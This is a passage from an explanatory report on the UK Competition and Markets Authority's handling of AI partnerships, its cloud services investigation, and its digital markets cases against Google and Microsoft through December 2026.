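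This clearance would not protect a company that hired the core team of a stronger developer. The CMA had said that acquiring a team with relevant know-how might fall within its powers even if no other assets were acquired. Such deals, known as "acqui-hires", are increasingly common in AI, Pizzetti and Marciniak write in the *New Law Journal*.

### Criticism of the OpenAI decision

Foxglove, one of the groups that had pressed the CMA to act in 2024, blamed politics for the outcome. In January 2025, the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for regulators to promote growth. It made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair. In February, it told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, Foxglove's co-executive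 director, Rosa Curling, pointed out that the CMA had left the case undecided for more than a year and then closed it within weeks of Gurr's arrival. She said that large technology firms had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, wrote that the decision was not "a clean bill of health" for the partnership. The CMA, which had to work within limits set by Parliament, found that it lacked jurisdiction but did not rule out competition concerns. Bamford attributed the length of the inquiry to changes in the partnership during the investigation.

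The timing is suggestive, but the earlier cases weaken Foxglove's argument. While Bokkerink was chair, the CMA had already decided that the Mistral deal and both Anthropic deals did not qualify, and Bamford signed those decisions as well as the one on OpenAI. Amazon also competes with Microsoft in cloud services, so Gurr's old job would not give him an obvious reason to favour Microsoft, and the argument depends on his having a broader sympathy for large technology firms. Political pressure could still have affected a close decision, because distinguishing a high level of material influence from de facto control requires judgement, and the CMA needed only to believe that there *may* have been a merger in order to proceed.

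The government has since made Gurr the permanent chair. The CMA blocked no mergers during his interim term, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited in *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy* (Yan, 2026). Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, told Yan that the appointment sent a "very positive" message to the largest technology firms. The government rejected the criticism and said it had reaffirmed the CMA's independence.

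Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* instead criticizes the law, arguing that merger control was designed to identify control, while power over AI developers increasingly comes through partial stakes and compute agreements. Germany's competition authority had likewise concluded that Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI fell outside merger control. The limits of merger law explain the British cases better than political pressure does, because both partnerships fell outside the rules for reasons unrelated to whether they were harmful. Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK turnover and share of supply were too small, and Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was too old to review.

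The CMA does not appear to have reviewed another AI partnership or staff-hiring deal between March 2025 and December 2026. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the CMA's main technology work in the first half of 2026 as its new digital markets regime, its cloud investigation and an inquiry into Microsoft's software licensing. Firms that the CMA designates under the new regime must notify it in advance of some share purchases, but this duty starts at a 15% holding, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*. A compute contract alone would not trigger the duty.

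## What came of the CMA's other plans, and how has the market changed?

The CMA said in April 2024 that, besides reviewing mergers, it would study cloud services, consider where to use its coming digital markets powers, and publish more research on AI. It completed the cloud study and has since used the new powers on search and mobile phones, but not on cloud services. Most of the promised research is hard to trace.

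| Plan in April 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investigate cloud services, including the effect of AI | Completed on 31 July 2025 |
| Consider using the new powers on compute | No formal cloud investigation; Amazon and Microsoft made voluntary changes |
| Consider using them on search | Google designated on 10 October 2025 |
| Consider using them on mobile ecosystems | Apple and Google designated on 22 October 2025 |
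| Consider using them on productivity software | Microsoft designation proposed on 16 October 2026, final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| Publish a chips paper, an autumn update, consumer research and a data protection statement | None listed on the CMA's page for the AI review in December 2025 |

### What the cloud investigation found

The cloud investigation began before the AI warning. Ofcom, the communications regulator, started studying the market in 2022 and referred it to the CMA in October 2023. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), its final decision, concluded that competition was not working well.

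UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing services, such as processing and storage, across the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5% to 10%. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the level in a well-functioning market, UK customers would pay about £500 million a year more.

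Customers stayed with their cloud provider partly because of egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Technical differences between clouds also made it expensive to move software or retrain staff. Cloud credits and discounts for committed spending also tie customers to a provider, but the CMA found that neither harmed competition in its current form. It found that credits might do so if they grew or their terms changed.

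The CMA found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were strong suppliers of the specialised chips that AI needs, partly through their partnerships with developers, and that other cloud providers were much weaker. But it found that AI had not yet materially changed how cloud providers competed. The chips had few customers, mostly model developers, and ordinary cloud customers could not use them in place of standard computing services. Selling access to AI models was still a small part of the three firms' business, and few customers chose a cloud because of its AI. The CMA expected that to change over time.

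In its cloud investigation, the CMA examined whether AI was changing competition between clouds. The first risk in its April 2024 warning was different: it feared that a cloud firm would use its chips to hold back a rival developer. The investigation's adverse findings concerned market concentration, barriers to switching and Microsoft's software licences. None was about withholding chips from a developer, so the decision does little to confirm or refute that risk.

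The findings on Microsoft's licences do show how foreclosure can work in practice. Amazon and Google need Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, to serve many of their cloud customers. For some products, they could pay Microsoft more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. Their estimated profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure, in which higher costs weaken competitors without driving them out. One large firm disadvantaging two others is quite different from a cloud provider withholding compute from a start-up, but the basic incentive is the same because Microsoft was supplying an input to its competitors.

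### Voluntary changes instead of cloud regulation

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board prioritise formal investigations of Microsoft and Amazon under the new digital markets powers. It called this the only effective remedy that could address all the problems it had found. On 31 March 2026, the board chose a different course, under which Microsoft and Amazon would reduce egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds, and the CMA would review progress after six months. Doug Gurr, the CMA's chair and a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

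The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise and predicted, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, that people would ask whether the CMA was making too little use of its powers. *Perfect is the enemy of good*, published by a competition research centre at George Washington University, had raised the opposite concern, that the CMA might intervene too much in pursuit of a "more perfect" cloud market.

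The CMA defended its choice as the quickest and most proportionate way to get results. A formal investigation can take nine months, and the CMA then needs a separate legal process to impose any rules. But neither company faces the penalties it would for breaking a formal requirement.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google, and had dropped the fees for customers who move their data to another provider. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move systems between providers. It planned another update for spring 2027 and had not ruled out a full investigation. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about login management and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software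 across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

These changes would only partly help an AI developer switch providers. Even with cheaper data transfers, a developer that had agreed to buy billions of dollars of computing from one provider would still be bound by that contract, and it would still have to rewrite any software it had built for that provider's chips. The FTC staff had found both obstacles in the partnerships they examined.

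### How the digital markets regime works

The new powers come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose digital markets regime took effect on 1 January 2025. The CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as search, if it finds that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance.

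Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for the designated firm, or to make other interventions to promote competition. It does not by itself require the firm to do anything, and it is not a finding that the firm broke the law. The CMA says the designations in the mobile cases last five years. Unlike in merger control, the CMA does not need to show that a firm has acquired control of another company, and it can adjust its rules as a market changes. But designation depends on a firm's power in an activity, so a partnership with an AI developer does not trigger it. If neither partner has entrenched power in a relevant activity, the CMA cannot use the regime to address the deal.

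### AI in Google search

Google handles more than 90% of searches in the UK. The CMA's designation of Google in general search and search advertising covered AI Overviews (the generated summaries that appear with search results) and AI Mode (which answers questions in a conversation). The CMA left out the Gemini assistant because it was uncertain how the market would develop, and said it would keep that decision under review.

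The CMA's theory in 2024 was that an incumbent would use its existing product to promote its assistant. The CMA can regulate how Google runs its search service, including AI Mode, but for now Gemini itself is outside the designation. This boundary is awkward, because a person can put the same question to either one.

The CMA has imposed several requirements on Google since then:

- From 3 June 2026, publishers gained the right to keep their content out of the AI features in Google search. The CMA described this as a world first that would strengthen publishers' bargaining position.
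- From 17 June, Google had to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The rule extends to the generative AI features in search, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).
- On the same day, the CMA imposed a requirement on data portability, which lets users take their data elsewhere.

The publisher rule relates to the CMA's concern about data. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers has little power to refuse Google its articles, while a developer without a search engine may have to pay for them. A right to opt out lets the newspaper withhold its articles from Google's AI features or try to negotiate a price.

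In September 2026, the CMA (2026) also proposed that people using Android phones or the Chrome browser be asked to choose a search service at first use and every year after that. Google would have to include AI assistants among the options if they met technical and security criteria. The CMA made this change because people were increasingly using services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity to search. It expected to decide by the end of 2026.

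The growth of those services is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the CMA's concern, since newcomers reached users despite Google's control of search and Android. The proposal rests on a narrower concern, that defaults still steer people who might otherwise choose a competitor.

The CMA's mobile designations cover Apple's and Google's operating systems, app distribution, browsers and browser engines. People reach AI products through these services, so the CMA could later write rules about how rival assistants work on phones. The designations themselves do not give those assistants any new rights.

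### Microsoft's office software and Copilot

The CMA's most direct action on AI bundling is its investigation into Microsoft's business software. It opened the investigation on 14 May 2026, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), and proposed designation on 16 October. The proposal covers Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases.

Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA thinks Microsoft's strength comes from the barriers customers face when they try to switch. The CMA plans to examine whether bundling discourages customers from buying alternatives, and whether other AI providers can compete with Microsoft's Copilot assistant on a "level playing field". It will also look at the licences that raised costs for Amazon and Google, so the investigation gives it a way to deal with one of the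 main problems from the cloud case without designating any company in the cloud market.

Microsoft disagrees with the proposal. It told reporters that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with competing services. The CMA can test part of that claim by checking whether a rival assistant can read a user's documents and calendar as easily as Copilot can.

The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The case closely matches the second risk in the April 2024 paper, including the product involved. But the CMA has so far only proposed a finding of market power, which is much weaker than a finding that Copilot has harmed competition.

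### The missing publications

The CMA had also promised a paper on AI chips, a general update in autumn 2024, consumer research with other digital regulators, and a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. In December 2025, the CMA's page for the AI review still listed nothing after the technical report of 16 April 2024. On that page, the CMA said it was building its AI work into its other activities and "may publish further AI updates externally from time to time".

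The page does not list everything the CMA publishes, and the other regulators could have released the joint work themselves. The absence of the chips paper and the autumn update is harder to explain, because both were part of the review. The CMA commissioned research in 2025 on how people use AI assistants to search the web, but that was for the Google case.

The lack of a chips paper matters most, because neither the cloud investigation nor the digital markets cases examined Nvidia's position.

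On 23 July 2024, the CMA did issue one joint statement on competition in generative AI, but with different partners: the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the FTC. It described much the same risks as the CMA's April paper and set out shared principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. It created no new powers, and each authority remained free to reach its own decisions. The statement shows that authorities outside Britain shared the CMA's concerns, but it adds no evidence that those concerns were correct.

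### New merger thresholds and pressure for growth

From 1 January 2025, the 2024 Act also changed the size tests for mergers. It raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, which removes some deals from review. But it added a test aimed at large firms that buy into small ones. The CMA can now review a merger if one party has at least a 33% share of supply in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient link to the UK. The deal does not have to increase that share.

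Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not meet the old size test, but Amazon's own size might be enough to meet the new one. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The change would not affect Google's investment in Anthropic, which the CMA did not rule out on size.

In May 2025, however, ministers issued the final version of their instructions to the CMA, known as the strategic steer, which asked it to support growth and investment and to take account of what foreign authorities were already doing in global markets. In *CMA completes its initial designations in mobile ecosystems and search*, the law firm Steptoe saw uncertainty over the digital markets regime because the government wanted to cut regulation and attract investors, including American technology companies. The CMA has nevertheless continued to use the regime, and it began the Microsoft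 case after Steptoe's comment.

In January 2026, the government opened a consultation on making the material influence and share of supply tests more predictable. A definition of material influence limited to shares, votes and board seats would exclude influence that comes from an AI compute contract. Including commercial dependence in the definition would preserve the approach the CMA took to Mistral.

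### Bigger deals, looser exclusivity

The partnerships changed faster than the rules. The sums in the table come from the companies' announcements in late 2025, and several are maximum amounts or long-term commitments rather than money already spent.

| Deal | Announced terms | How it bears on the CMA's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion | Fits: a chip supplier would fund its own customer |
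| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | Microsoft to hold about 27%, worth some $135 billion; OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services | Both ways: closer financial ties, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new compute |
| Amazon and OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI to buy $38 billion of cloud services over seven years | Mostly against: OpenAI gained another major supplier |
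| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Investments of up to $5 billion and $10 billion; Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud services | Both ways: more suppliers for Anthropic, but more ties to the largest firms |

In early 2024, the obvious danger was that one cloud firm would gain control of one developer, as Microsoft seemed well placed to do with OpenAI. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was buying from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, among others, and Anthropic had agreements with all three of the largest cloud providers. A supplier that refused to sell chips to either developer would now be more likely to lose the business to a competitor, so it has less reason to attempt the kind of foreclosure the CMA described.

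But the developers still depended on a small group of suppliers, some of which now had stakes in more than one developer. Microsoft, for example, had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two rivals may gain less from competition between them than an investor in one, although this depends on the size of its stakes and whether it can influence either company. The large purchase commitments also create a risk for smaller developers, because capacity that a provider has promised to OpenAI is unavailable to others until the provider builds more.

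Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are stronger evidence against the CMA's fear about inputs. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, and reported that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had no partnership with any of the six firms on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and US export controls restricted its access to Nvidia's best chips.

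A business that can run a capable open model is less vulnerable if a large firm restricts access to its own models, but it still needs computers to run it on. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their cloud platforms within weeks of its release, so they could earn money from a competitor's model without investing in it. Open models weaken large firms' control over who can build AI products more than their control over the computers those products run on.
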